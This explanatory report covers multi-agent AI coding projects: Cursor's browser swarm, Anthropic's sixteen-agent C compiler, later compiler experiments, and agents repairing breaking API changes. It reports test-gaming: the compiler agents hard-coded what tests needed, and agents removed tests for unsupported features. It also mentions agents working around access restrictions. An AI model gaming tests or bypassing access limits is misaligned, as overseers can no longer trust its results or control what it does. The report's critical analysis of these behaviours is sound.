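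Cursor allowed commits with small errors, expecting other agents to fix them soon. Lin reports that the error rate stayed low and steady, but such a rate can still mean that the project almost never compiles. For example, if 2% of commits break something and each break lasts for 200 commits, which is 12 minutes at the peak rate, then about four things are broken at any moment. If the breaks are independent, the chance that nothing is broken is e⁻⁴, or about 2%. Lin acknowledges that the code was perhaps rarely completely clean, and suggests keeping a separate version that an agent regularly repairs before release. Allowing small errors seems reasonable for a research project, but anyone who wants to run the program would need that separate version.

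### What people did between runs

Lin writes that the system needed no intervention from Cursor once it started, and told Willison that people could stop a run but not steer it. There is no obvious reason to doubt this for the week-long run, but the whole research project lasted about three weeks, and people rewrote the instructions between runs.

Cursor initially told the agents to implement the web standards and fix bugs, and they went deep into features that few pages use. It left speed out of the instructions because it assumed that speed was an obvious requirement, so people had to add explicit requirements and time limits. Agents also wrote code that used up memory or froze, and they didn't always notice, so Cursor gave them tools to manage the browser's processes. The structure of the simple version without JavaScript couldn't be extended into a full browser, which Lin blames on the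 original specification.

A later run gave the agents a list of libraries they must not use. It also split the code into many self-contained packages, which left the project badly broken until the agents got it working again a few days later. This is good evidence that the system could recover from errors without help. People still had to choose what to change in the instructions, which they did by looking at the browser and noticing what was wrong with it.

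People also chose some of the first subtasks. Cursor split the browser into several streams of work, such as CSS, and gave each stream its own instructions and its own machine. With 2,000 agents and 300 to a machine, there would have been about seven streams. The agents chose the thousands of smaller subtasks within those streams.

When Cursor released a version of the harness to customers in February 2026, it added an initial step in which agents propose a plan and wait for human approval. It did so because a slightly wrong assumption can ruin a long unattended run, according to Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview*.

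### Did it compile?

Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build*, reports that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, announced on X that the browser "kind of works", and that over six million people viewed the post. The first outside attempts to run it went badly. On January 16 the pseudonymous developer embedding-shapes (2026) published a widely read criticism, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*. The developer got 34 errors and 94 warnings from the compiler, and found no commit among the last 100 that compiled cleanly. The project's automated checks were also failing.

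At the peak rate, 100 commits took only six minutes, so this test couldn't establish that the browser had never compiled. embedding-shapes also guessed that the agents had never run the compiler. They were running it regularly in the run that Lin showed Willison six days later, but may not have been in the earlier one. The more basic complaint, which is harder to answer, is that Cursor published screenshots and a link to the code without identifying any version that worked, so nobody could check what it had shown.

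Lin replied on the forum Hacker News, as wilsonzlin, that the build errors had been fixed and that the failing test was not a standard check. Willison tried the browser on January 19, after Cursor had added build instructions. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, reports that it displayed Google's home page and his own blog legibly. A huge plus sign floated near Google's search button, and the blog repeated a closing quotation mark several times. In the later demonstration, GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN were usable but slow. JavaScript was off because an agent had decided to disable it while other agents were still working on it.

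It is still unclear who repaired the build. One forum reader asked Lin whether an agent had fixed it alone, an agent had fixed it on instruction, or a person had. Others found a commit that seemed to involve Cursor's agent, and several user names among the recent fixes. The agents had left the published code broken, and outsiders drew attention to it.

### Borrowed parts and the quality of the rest

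Critics also objected to the phrase "from scratch". The agents had used an existing library, Taffy, for two common kinds of page layout, and an existing JavaScript engine, QuickJS, although other agents were building a new engine for the project. Lin told Willison that the instructions had never specified which parts the agents should write themselves. The agent that added QuickJS apparently did so as a temporary substitute, so that it could continue without waiting for the new engine.

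In the forum reply, Lin, posting as wilsonzlin, agreed that some core parts shouldn't be borrowed and said that work had begun to remove many of them. Lin proposed that a browser could still count as "from scratch" if it used only libraries that other major browsers also use. Lin denied that the agents had merely connected existing parts, and said that the project was developing its own text, painting and JavaScript systems. But the JavaScript engine had started as a copy of Lin's earlier personal work, so even that part wasn't entirely new. The display faults still suggest that FastRender wasn't a repackaged version of an existing browser.

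Gregory Terzian, a browser engineer, accepted that the agents had neither copied an existing browser nor just connected libraries, but he thought this made the result worse. In reply to wilsonzlin, he called it "a uniquely bad design" that could never support a real browser, and objected that the central drawing loop didn't follow the web standards. He thinks agents could help build a browser if human experts set the patterns for them to follow.

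In February, Software Improvement Group, a company that sells code analysis, published a more systematic assessment. *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) estimates that the code would have taken about 110 person-years to write at normal productivity. It rates maintainability at 1.3 out of 5, among the worst 5% of systems the company sees, and architecture at 2.1. A typical change would take about four times as long as in a system rated 4. The company has an interest in finding code that needs governing, but its ratings agree with Terzian's reading. It didn't test how well the browser followed the standards. It also analyzed the code only once, so it couldn't measure whether quality declined as agents kept adding to it, which the benchmark SlopCodeBench measures.

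By then embedding-shapes had built a rival browser by directing one Codex agent for three days. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, describes the result as a basic browser in 20,000 lines of Rust, the language FastRender also uses. It used no outside Rust libraries, although it relied on the operating system to draw images and text. It covered less than FastRender attempted and had a person in charge throughout, so it isn't a fair test of the swarm, but it does make a million lines look like a poor measure of progress. Willison, who had been impressed by FastRender, later told another forum commenter, Imustaskforhelp, that there was still no compelling example of a swarm of agents doing something worthwhile.

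### The Solid-to-React migration

Cursor also tried having agents work unattended on its own product. They spent over three weeks moving its code from Solid to React, two libraries for building user interfaces. They added 266,000 lines and removed 193,000. In January the change was passing Cursor's automated checks, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review.

This task had a better-defined result than the browser, since the new interface should do whatever the old one did. The difficulty was the size of the change. A person reading at a brisk 500 lines an hour would need about 23 working weeks to read all 459,000 lines, much longer than the agents took to write them. According to Bytes' *Cursor dumps Solid, birthday ruined*, Cursor engineer Lauren Tan confirmed in August 2026 that the company had eventually moved from Solid to React, but that doesn't mean it used the agents' version.

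A smaller experiment went further, ending with code that Cursor merged. An agent rewrote a slow video renderer in Rust, making it 25 times faster while reproducing the same images as before. A reviewer could learn most of what they would want to know from a single comparison of the old and new output.

### Cursor's second attempt at a swarm

In April, Cursor and the chip maker NVIDIA had the harness make 235 small programs run faster on NVIDIA's chips, a task with a numerical score. Lin, Modi and colleagues report in *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system* that it worked for three weeks without a developer and made 149 of the programs faster than their starting versions, which a single agent had already optimised. The agents could measure every attempt, and the benchmark rejected any result faster than the chip could physically achieve.

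By July, Lin was describing the browser as a proof of concept that "fell far short of polished software". Cursor had rebuilt the harness and compared the old and new versions on another large task, which was to write a copy of the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. The agents had no access to the original code, the internet or the tests Cursor would use to grade their work.

With Cursor's Grok 4.5 model, the old system made 68,000 commits in about two hours, roughly 70 times the new system's pace. It also ran into more than 70,000 merge conflicts, cases where two agents had changed the same code in incompatible ways, and Cursor had to pause it. A single file accounted for 7,771 of the conflicts, and planners who were unaware of one another created three separate packages for the same database language. The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours and passed 80%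 of the tests. Lin had said in January that workers on the browser had "minimal conflicts", and a browser may be easier to divide. Still, the old system's results make the browser agents' peak of 1,000 commits an hour seem weak evidence that they were getting much done.

Several of the fixes restored kinds of oversight that Cursor had removed earlier. Planners now record their design decisions in shared documents, a neutral agent resolves merge conflicts, and separate reviewers look for mistakes. Agents can flag a file that has grown too large, and another agent splits it up. Agents may also break other agents' code when a central part needs to change, if they leave a comment explaining why.

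In the runs where Claude Fable 5 did the planning, both the old and new systems eventually passed every test, but the old one used 64,305 lines of code for the database engine and the new one used 9,908. The test scores alone would not have shown this difference.

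## Anthropic's C compiler written by sixteen agents

While Cursor was experimenting with layers of planners, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran sixteen agents without a planner. The agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, were to write a C compiler that could build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini's February 2026 account, is largely about tests, which he ended up using for much of what a manager would otherwise do.

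A C compiler turns human-readable code into instructions a processor can execute. *CCC vs GCC* (harshanu.space, 2026), an independent test of Anthropic's compiler, divides this work into four stages. A preprocessor pulls in shared files and expands abbreviations. The compiler proper translates the result into assembly language, a readable form of the processor's instructions. An assembler converts that into machine code, and a linker joins the pieces into one program. GCC, the established free compiler, has been in development since 1987.

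### Sixteen agents and no planner

Each agent worked in its own container, an isolated environment with a separate copy of the code and no internet access. A short script started Claude Code with a fixed prompt and restarted it whenever it stopped. The prompt described the problem and asked the agent to break it into small pieces, track its work, decide what to do next and continue until the result was perfect. The script ran in an endless loop, so no agent could end its work by declaring the compiler finished, although one accidentally ran a command that killed its own loop.

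The agents shared out the work with text files:

1. An agent claims a task by adding a file to a shared folder, with a name such as parse_if_statement.txt.
2. If another agent has already claimed that task, the version-control system Git rejects the second claim, and the agent picks something else.
3. The agent does the work, merges the other agents' changes into its copy, uploads the result and deletes its claim.
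4. The script starts a new session in a fresh container.

Each lock covered a single task, so an agent held up only those that wanted the same task, whereas Cursor's twenty agents had queued for a lock on one shared file. Apart from the locks, the agents could communicate only through the notes and code they left in the project. A new session began with no memory of earlier ones, so Carlini told the agents to keep detailed README and progress files. He reports that an agent usually took the "next most obvious" problem.

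### Failing tests as a list of subtasks

A compiler test is usually a small C program with a known result. If the new compiler translates it wrongly, fixing the failure becomes a subtask for an agent, which can rerun the test to see when the subtask is done. With hundreds of tests failing independently, sixteen agents could each take a different one. The agents used the test suite to choose tasks and check results, and claim files to divide the tasks among themselves, instead of relying on a human manager.

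This only works if the tests are right, since an agent will work towards whatever passes them. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the environment where the agents ran them. He searched for good compiler test suites, wrote scripts to build open-source programs, watched for mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. The harness printed only a few lines of output to save space in the context window. It put the word ERROR and the reason on the same line so that an agent could search for errors.

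Agents would also spend hours running tests, so he added an option to run a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could tell when its own change had broken something, while other agents got different samples. If the samples are independent, sixteen agents running 10% each would together cover about 81% of the tests.

Once the compiler passed 99% of the test suite, each agent took a different open-source program, such as SQLite or the scripting language Lua, and worked on getting it to compile. This method stopped working when they reached the Linux kernel, because building the kernel is one enormous task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

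### Splitting the kernel with GCC

To solve this, Carlini compiled most of the kernel with GCC and only a random selection of files with the new compiler. Files from the two compilers can go into the same kernel, so if that kernel fails, the fault is presumably in the files the new compiler compiled. Suppose the kernel had only eight files, and the new compiler mistranslated files 3 and 6.

1. Agent A uses the new compiler for files 2, 3 and 7, and GCC for the other five. The kernel doesn't boot, so the fault is in 2, 3 or 7.
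2. Agent A switches file 2 to GCC, and the kernel still fails. It switches file 7 as well, leaving only file 3, and the kernel fails again. Agent A now has a bug to fix in the way the compiler handles file 3.
3. Agent B starts with files 1, 5 and 6. It narrows the failure to file 6 in the same way, while A is still busy with file 3.
4. Agent C tries files 4 and 8. The kernel boots, so C draws another selection.

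A single failure has become two subtasks. The search also scales well. A standard kernel configuration has 2,844 C files, according to harshanu.space, and halving the set of possible culprits each round would find one faulty file in at most 12 rounds.

Some faults appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together, so testing files one at a time would not reveal them. For example, the compiler's output for each of two files might be slightly too large, but overflow a fixed area of memory only when both are included. To find such pairs, Carlini used delta debugging, which keeps removing files from a failing set as long as the failure persists.

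### What the compiler could and couldn't do

The project took two weeks, nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions and just under $20,000 of model use. The agents wrote 100,000 lines of Rust without using outside libraries. The compiler could build a version of Linux 6.9 that booted on x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" tests, and compiled SQLite, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom.

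On x86, though, the compiler used GCC for the code that runs in the old 16-bit mode these processors start up in. Linux limits that code to 32 kilobytes, and the new compiler's version took more than 60. The compiler's own assembler and linker were still buggy, and Carlini's demonstration used GCC's.

harshanu.space tried to build the x86 kernel three days after the announcement. All 2,844 C files compiled without an error, but the linker then reported 40,784 errors, because the compiler had written faulty entries in tables that the kernel depends on. This build appears to have used the new compiler's own assembler for the C files, which may be why it failed where Carlini's had succeeded. The project's later README, Anthropic's *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, describes the built-in assembler and linker as the default and lists Linux among the programs that the compiler can build. Claude wrote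 all of that README except one paragraph, in which a human warns that the documentation may contain false claims.

The compiled programs were slow. Carlini acknowledges that they were less efficient than those GCC produces with all its optimisations turned off. *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a satirical Chips and Cheese article with real measurements, found that eight standard benchmark programs ran at less than 30% of their usual speed on average. One of them, a version of GCC, kept crashing on an ARM processor.

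harshanu.space found a much larger gap with SQLite. The copy built by the new compiler gave correct answers, but a set of 42 database operations took 2 hours and 6 minutes, against 10.3 seconds for a copy that GCC had built without optimisation. One query accounts for about 98% of that time, and the other 41 operations together were roughly ten times slower. The article blames the slow query on the compiler's habit of moving values in and out of memory, repeated over about a billion steps.

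That explanation can't account for this query, which took 158,000 times as long. If every step takes ten times as long, so does the whole query, however many steps it has. The copy of SQLite compiled by GCC finished in 0.047 seconds, which is too fast for a billion steps, so it presumably used a shortcut, such as an index, that the other copy didn't use. If so, the new compiler had probably mistranslated part of SQLite without making any answers wrong, and a test that checked only the answers would have passed.

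Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini set up continuous integration, which runs the tests automatically on each change, and stricter rules to stop agents from breaking working code. These measures helped, but later features and fixes still often broke things that had worked. He tried hard to remove several of the compiler's limitations but did not fully succeed, and he concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do.

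### What reviewers made of the code

Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler system, read the source code and its history. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) calls the compiler a competent textbook implementation, the kind a strong team of undergraduates might produce early in a project. He was impressed that the agents had kept a consistent architecture across so many parts, but he saw nothing new in the design, which closely follows LLVM and GCC.

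Lattner learned most from the mistakes, several of which suggest that the agents aimed to pass tests rather than build something general. The optimiser reads back assembly text the compiler has just written, though it would normally work on a more structured form of the program. According to Lattner, the compiler also seems unable to read the system's header files, which contain shared declarations that almost every C program includes, so the agents hard-coded what the tests needed. He expects the compiler to do badly on programs outside its test suite.

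The first bug report fits that prediction. Within hours of the release, a user found that the README's example, a program that prints a greeting, failed on newly installed copies of Fedora and Ubuntu because the compiler couldn't find two standard headers. A thorough suite of C programs can't catch this if it runs only on machines where the headers are in the expected place.

Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), by a developer who has written several commercial compilers, also found the code surprisingly well organised. But the compiler accepts many programs it should reject, such as ones that do arithmetic on a whole record instead of a number. The article attributes this to training data, because most published code has already been compiled and so contains few such errors. The tests seem at least as likely a cause. If a suite consists mostly of valid programs,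 a compiler that never rejects anything will do very well on it. The article points to a free set of tests that check whether a compiler rejects such programs, which would have given the agents the missing checks as subtasks.

It also found code for a standard optimisation, reusing a value instead of calculating it twice, that had no effect on the compiler's output in a few trials. A compiled program gives the same answer with or without the optimisation, so only a test that inspected the machine code would detect the problem.

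Reviewers disagree about how original the work is. Carlini calls it a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access. The term normally means that the programmers have never seen the code they are replacing, and Claude's training data included GCC and LLVM. Lattner says that Claude in effect translated large parts of both into Rust, but he considers it ridiculous to object, since he learned from GCC himself. A Shape of Code post reports that a search for some of the compiler's source comments found no copies. That is compatible with Lattner's claim, because a model can reproduce a design without copying the wording.

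### Who divided up the work?

InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes a critic who pointed out that a human engineer had to keep redesigning the tests and working around problems. Carlini's account supports this. He never debugged code alongside an agent, according to the README, but he changed what the agents could see and measure during the project.

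| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Build an optimising compiler that is compatible with GCC and can compile Linux | Carlini |
| Use an intermediate form of code in which each variable gets its value only once, to make optimisation easier | Carlini |
| Design the rest of the architecture | The agents |
| Choose the test suites | Carlini |
| Choose which failing test to work on, and how to fix it | The agents |
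| Divide the kernel into separate problems | Carlini |
| Assign special jobs, such as merging duplicate code, speeding up the output and criticising the design | Carlini |
| Require changes to pass automatic tests | Carlini |
| Stop | Carlini |

The agents' largest contribution to dividing up the work was probably the compiler's architecture. Lattner found that the first major commit set out the basic structure of the whole compiler, before there was much for sixteen agents to divide. Carlini says he specified only some aspects of the design and gave no detail on how to implement them, though Shape of Code guessed that people had supplied detailed specifications for the connections between the parts. A model trained on the code of many compilers wouldn't need much more guidance than Carlini describes.

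After that, the agents chose thousands of small repairs from a list that other people's tests had generated. This is real autonomy in choosing subtasks, but it is limited. The kernel shows the limit most clearly, because the agents had no list to choose from and kept colliding until Carlini used GCC to make one. He didn't test whether a planning agent, like those in Cursor's hierarchy, would have thought of using GCC.

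### Why a compiler is a favourable case

Few kinds of software come with as good a verifier as a C compiler does. C has a published standard, large collections of test programs and a mature compiler that gives the right answer for almost any new test. A team building a website has no finished copy of the site from which to swap in files one at a time. Lattner adds that compilers divide into layers with well-known names and purposes, which makes them easy for both people and models to learn.

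Developers of another compiler written by Claude Code reached a similar view. Their compiler is for Axon, a small programming language, and comes with mathematical proofs of correctness. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (2026) calls compiler correctness "in many ways an ideal context" for agents. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026), which tests the same compiler, warns that an agent may reason less well about most other software because researchers have studied it less intensively.

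Those advantages also make the speed hard to interpret. Some people compared the agents' two weeks with GCC's 37 years of development. Steve Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that GCC already handled all of C as it existed in 1987, and that the later decades went into new processors, new features and better optimisation. The agents started with the results of that work, in their training data and in the tests.

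Even so, the tests and examples can't explain everything, because earlier models had them too. Carlini had given each model in the Claude 4 series the same project. The earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 was the first whose compiler passed large test suites, but it couldn't compile any large real program.

### Later attempts

By the summer of 2026, much cheaper models could write a C compiler, although the goal was less ambitious. In *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek V4 Flash and a hierarchy of managers, each responsible for one part of the project. The managers divided the work, reviewed the results and decided whether to accept them. The researchers supplied a specification and external tests, and started each of the two phases.

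The agents wrote about 220,000 lines of Rust in 123 hours, for $44 of model use. The compiler passed all 220 programs in one C test suite and compiled SQLite. It initially got 61 of 100 randomly generated programs right, and 93 after repairs. The other seven timed out, as they did with the established compiler Clang. Model use cost about 450 times less than in Carlini's project, but the reported tests don't include the Linux kernel, so the costs aren't directly comparable.

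In a second experiment by Huang and colleagues, agents maintained the tests as well as the compiler. Two different models each continued developing a compiler that an earlier run had completed, starting with the same test programs. DeepSeek's branch passed all 1,820 of its final tests, but the agents had removed 50 of the original 1,870. They documented their reasons, some of which look legitimate, such as tests meant for other processors, but they also excluded some features that the compiler didn't support. The other model, GLM 5.2, passed 1,445 of 1,448 tests after applying its own filters, so either pass rate means little without the list of exclusions.

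Stronger models can also do more of the planning. *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* describes a run in June 2026 in which Claude Fable 5 wrote about 5,100 lines of a small kernel modelled on the one in Windows. *Fable 5's 38-Minute Kernel, Part II* explains that the model first divided the job into seven tasks, ordered by their dependencies, and then worked through them. It caught two bugs before the kernel first booted. The seven tasks follow the structure of Microsoft's kernel, so the model had a good example to copy, but it didn't need failing tests to find its next subtask. According to the sequel, the result is a small core and nowhere near the whole Windows kernel.

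In *TinyMonOS*, Monperrus (2026) addressed the parts that Carlini's agents had left unfinished. In July, a single Claude Sonnet 5 agent wrote a small operating system, then the assembler, C compiler and linker needed to build it. The compiler handles only the parts of C that the project uses, and the three tools total about 6,000 lines. They took 6.2 hours of agent activity, compared with 35 minutes for the first version of the operating system.

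This agent wrote its own tests, and some of them shared its mistakes. In one case, the assembler left a factor out of the multiplication that calculated positions in a list. A test that wrote values to a list and read them back still passed because both operations used the same wrong position. The error appeared only when a program read a list that Linux had written. Of the 113 defects that Monperrus counted in the system, 45 produced no error message.

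Like Carlini, the agent used GCC as a reference at first. It rewrote the operating system in its simplified C and checked that version with GCC before trying its own compiler. To remove GCC, it used a test that needs no reference. GCC built the first version of the compiler, which compiled its own source code to make a second version, and the second compiled the same code to make a third. The second and third versions had to be identical, byte for byte. A compiler can pass this test and still mistranslate features that its own code never uses, so the agent also booted the operating system and compared its text output with the expected text.

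Monperrus wrote no code, chose no tests and contributed two technical remarks, one of which removed an unnecessary phase from the agent's plan. The agent did much more of the work of dividing the project into subtasks than the agents in Carlini's project did. But it stopped after every phase of work on the compiler tools to wait for permission, and half of the 28 prompts in the session just told it to continue, with words such as "go" and "proceed". Carlini's endless loop would have made those prompts unnecessary.

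## Repairing software when an API changes

Carlini's agents used no outside libraries, so nothing that their compiler depended on could change while they worked. But a typical application uses dozens of libraries and online services that other people maintain. It uses each one through an API, the set of functions or requests that one program makes available to others. A change to an API is a breaking change if it makes existing code that uses the API fail or give different results.

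API changes that break software are common. For *TimeMachine-bench*, Fujii, Morishita and colleagues (2026) took Python projects whose tests passed with the library versions of their time, then reran the tests on the same code with the versions available in July 2025. At least one test failed in 36.8% of the projects.

A breaking API change tests an agent's self-direction in a way that a bug report doesn't, because the failure starts outside the project and nobody has written a request describing it. The agent has to work out what changed and what to do about it. The model may also have learned the old version of the API, because its training data contains years of code written before the change.

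### Four kinds of breaking change

A renamed or removed function is the easiest kind of API change to notice. Version 10 of glob, a JavaScript library that finds files by name, replaced glob.sync with globSync, and code that still uses the old name fails when it runs. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of an upgrade in which a bot changed the version number and a human had to change the code.

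Functions also change the arguments they accept. The plotting library seaborn replaced the option bw with bw_method and bw_adjust. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) shows the small model GPT-4o mini using the old option even though the prompt named the new version of seaborn.

Some changes alter what a function does without causing an error. In version 3 of lodash, a general-purpose JavaScript library, a program could ask the sample function for three random items from a list. Version 4 ignores the number and returns one item. The call still runs because JavaScript doesn't check how many arguments a function receives. *Who Broke Me?* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat bot for coffee-shop polls that ended up with an empty list of venues as a result. Even an improvement can cause problems. Python's sum() now adds decimal numbers more accurately, so its totals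 may no longer match those in an old ledger (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Accepted but Wrong*).

The last kind is a change to a remote service or its access rules. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) lists moved web addresses, new data formats and new authentication methods among the changes that make an agent's stored instructions out of date. An installed library stays the same until somebody upgrades it, but a remote service can change for all its users at once, on a date its owner picks. The repair may require a new key or a paid plan, which only a person can supply, although some agents work around access restrictions instead.

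### Six steps to recovery

1. Detect the failure, through a test, a compiler error or a crash.
2. Find the cause. Running the same code with the old and new versions shows whether the upgrade is responsible.
3. Read the current documentation for the exact version in use, or the library's own source code, instead of relying on the model's memory.
4. Choose between adapting the code and pinning the old version, which means telling the installer not to upgrade it.
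5. Patch every use, including indirect ones.
6. Verify the result with the new version, using inputs that the change affects.

Pinning is quick and sometimes sensible. After an outage, GitHub said it would pin the dependency involved to a version known to be compatible, according to ilert's *Postmortem Library*. But a pinned library misses later security fixes, and users of a remote service usually can't pin it.

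There is very little evidence on how well agents choose between adapting code to a new API and going back to the old version, because designers of the main benchmarks forbid going back or reject any result that does it. They do this because, as Fujii and colleagues point out, going back is the most straightforward way to make failing tests pass. The restriction is reasonable for measuring repair skill, but a real maintainer might prefer a one-line change that pins the old version today to a risky rewrite of twenty files.

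### pandas 2.0: a missing function

pandas is a Python library for working with tables. In older versions, table.append(row) returned a copy of the table with an extra row. Version 2.0 removed the function, and its replacement is concat, which joins a list of tables. One of the tasks that Fujii and colleagues selected is a program for checking files of genetic data, which has to move from pandas 1.3.5 to 2.3.1. An agent could repair it like this:

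1. The tests fail with an error message stating that a DataFrame, the pandas name for a table, has no attribute called append.
2. The agent compares the installed version with the one the project was written for and finds that it has crossed 2.0.
3. It looks up the removal and finds concat.
4. It adapts the code. The task also moves to Python 3.12, which is newer than pandas 1.3.5, so pinning pandas would probably mean keeping an old Python too.
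5. It searches the project for other uses. Ordinary Python lists also have an append function, which still works, so it can't simply replace every match.
6. It reruns the tests and checks that the table has the right shape.

The table needs checking because this program stores its extra row as a Series, the pandas type for a single row or column. The old function added a Series as a row, but concat puts its values in a new column and reports no error. The agent has to turn the Series into a one-row table before passing it to concat.

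The upgrade also removed two options from the function that reads the file, so fixing one error exposes the next. The task is still rated easy, meaning a person could finish it in under 15 minutes. Each error message names what is missing, and an agent that can run the tests gets a new clue after every attempt.

### NumPy 2: a counter that stops

NumPy, the numerical library that pandas is built on, has number types that include float32, which holds about seven significant digits, and float64, which holds about sixteen. Adding an ordinary Python decimal number to a single float32 value produced a float64 in NumPy 1 but produces a float32 in NumPy 2.

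Suppose a program counts events by starting with a float32 zero and adding 1.0 each time. In NumPy 1, the first addition converts the total to a float64, and the count continues normally. In NumPy 2, the total remains a float32, which can't represent 16,777,217. Once the count reaches 16,777,216 (2²⁴), adding 1.0 no longer changes it, and NumPy raises no error.

Each of the six steps is now harder. A test that counts to a hundred passes with both versions, so the agent has nothing to investigate. If someone later notices that the count looks low, they have to trace the error to a plus sign, with no missing name to connect it to NumPy. NumPy's documentation describes the change, but the agent would need a reason to read it. It also can't find the other affected lines by searching for a function name, because the new rule applies to ordinary arithmetic throughout the program.

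The agent can easily make the repair by starting the counter as a float64, then check that the total still rises past 16,777,216. It is harder for the agent to know that it needs to test a number that large.

### When the agent knows which version to use

Many benchmarks specify which library version the model should write for. Misra and colleagues wrote 328 small Python problems about documented changes in 26 libraries. Each prompt names a version, and hidden tests check the answer. The best models of the time solved 48–51% in one attempt. Seeing the error from one visible test raised scores substantially, from 44% to 68% for GPT-4.1 mini. These models are now several generations old. Most of the library versions were released before the models' training ended, so the test measures whether a model can keep known versions apart and is weaker evidence of how well it would handle a new one.

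Java has larger benchmarks. *BUMP* (2024) contains 571 reproducible dependency upgrades that each broke one of 153 projects, and *Breaking-Good* (2024) reports that 243 of them are compilation failures, which are easy to detect. *MigrationBench* (2025) contains more than 5,000 projects to migrate from Java 8 to a later version that the task specifies. *FreshBrew* (2025) requires a migrated project to keep its test coverage, so an agent can't succeed by deleting tests.

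Codex with GPT-5.5 got very different results on two 2026 benchmarks, both called DepBench. For one, described in *DepRepair*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 95 upgrades of ten popular libraries, such as the testing library JUnit. Codex repaired 87.4% of them, even though it couldn't run the project's tests while it worked. It repaired 48.8% of the 203 upgrades in the other benchmark, by Luo and colleagues, where it could run tests.

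Familiarity with the upgrades probably explains part of the gap. All ten libraries in the smaller set had well-documented upgrades, and GPT-5.5 has presumably seen many projects make them. The larger set came from upgrades that Dependabot and similar bots had proposed. Its designers started with 4,660 proposals in which humans had also changed code or tests. They kept only cases where the project passed before the upgrade, failed after it, and passed again with the developer's repair. The repair also had to fail without the upgrade, which prevents an agent from passing while keeping the old library.

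The agents in the larger test had an hour per task and were told which upgrade to make, but not what it would break. The best combination, GPT-5.5 in GitHub's Copilot CLI, solved 49.3% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 43.3% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 28.1%. Ten combinations of model and harness together left 65 tasks unsolved. The harness also affected the results, as GPT-5.5 solved 100 tasks in Copilot CLI and 70 in Claude Code.

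The most common problem in the 1,262 failed runs was an incomplete migration, which appeared in 36.5% of them. In one task, a library for the code-hosting service GitLab had changed its identification numbers from one integer type to a larger one. Two agents updated the part of the project that connected to GitLab, but left in place a helper function that converted the numbers back to the smaller type. The compiler didn't catch this failure of the fifth recovery step because the conversion was valid code.

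Another failure is harder to judge. When a database project upgraded its engine for Gremlin, a query language, adding one to the largest allowed integer began to raise an error. Two agents wrote code to preserve the old behaviour and failed the hidden test, which required the error. In *Accepted but Wrong*, by contrast, what the program must do stays fixed, and a repair usually has to reproduce the old output. The same kind of repair could therefore pass one benchmark and fail the other. The instruction "upgrade this library" doesn't specify whether users should see the new behaviour, so an agent working alone has to guess or ask.

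### Does reading the documentation help?

In the *DepRepair* experiments, agents did worse when given the raw changelog to make up for their outdated memory. Codex's score fell from 87.4% to 73.7%, and Claude Code's from 81.1% to 57.9%. A method that first condensed the changelog into short rules, such as an old name and its replacement, scored 89.5% with GPT-5.5, though this wasn't significantly better than Codex without the changelog.

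*DepRepair* links the drop in scores to runs that produced no changes. That explanation is doubtful because the counts are inconsistent. Codex without the changelog is listed with 83 passes and 21 empty patches, a total of 104, but there were only 95 tasks. The drop may still be real, since it appeared with both agents. But the models probably already knew about these upgrades, so the changelogs added little useful information and a lot of irrelevant text. For a library released last week, even a messy changelog might be much better than none.

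Luo and colleagues also tried giving agents a short set of instructions similar to the recovery steps above: confirm the version, extract rules from the documentation for that version, search for every affected use, and check the result. With these instructions, Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5 solved 115 tasks, up from 100, and Codex solved 105, up from 99. The gains are modest, but the instructions take almost no effort to add.

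### When the agent has to find the cause

*Who Broke Me?* tests agents on 100 library upgrades that changed behaviour but not the interface. The agent gets the broken project and the error message, but no details of what changed. Two low-priced open models, Qwen3-Coder and GLM-4.5-Air, repaired an average of 49.7% and 60.0% of the projects, respectively, over three rounds.

In 61% of its runs, Qwen3-Coder read neither the documentation nor the source code of the upgraded library. For GLM-4.5-Air, the figure was 83%. In about two thirds of the failed runs, the agent never identified the function that had changed. While working on the coffee-shop bot, the agent kept editing the function named in the failed tests until it ran out of steps, although the fault was in the call to lodash.

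The researchers then automated the second recovery step. Their tool runs the failing test with both library versions, records what every call into the library returns, and picks out a call whose result differs. It also gives the agent the relevant part of the library's code changes. With this help, the agent traced the failure to lodash within five steps and fixed the bot after 26. The overall pass rates rose to 58.0% and 67.3%. But the evidence pointed to the right function in only 51 of the 100 cases. The tool can't observe changes that act through operators, such as NumPy 2's type rule.

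Stronger models may investigate more. In the study by Luo and colleagues, GPT-5.5 inspected the library's code or interface in 74–88% of its runs. Those agents had the name of the library they were upgrading, though, which gave them a reason to look there.

The broadest test of diagnosis is *RepoRescue* by Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026). It contains 193 Python projects that worked in their original environment and fail in a modern one. The agent receives the project and the failing environment, but no bug report or list of incompatibilities. Five systems each made the original tests pass in 36.8–51.8% of the projects.

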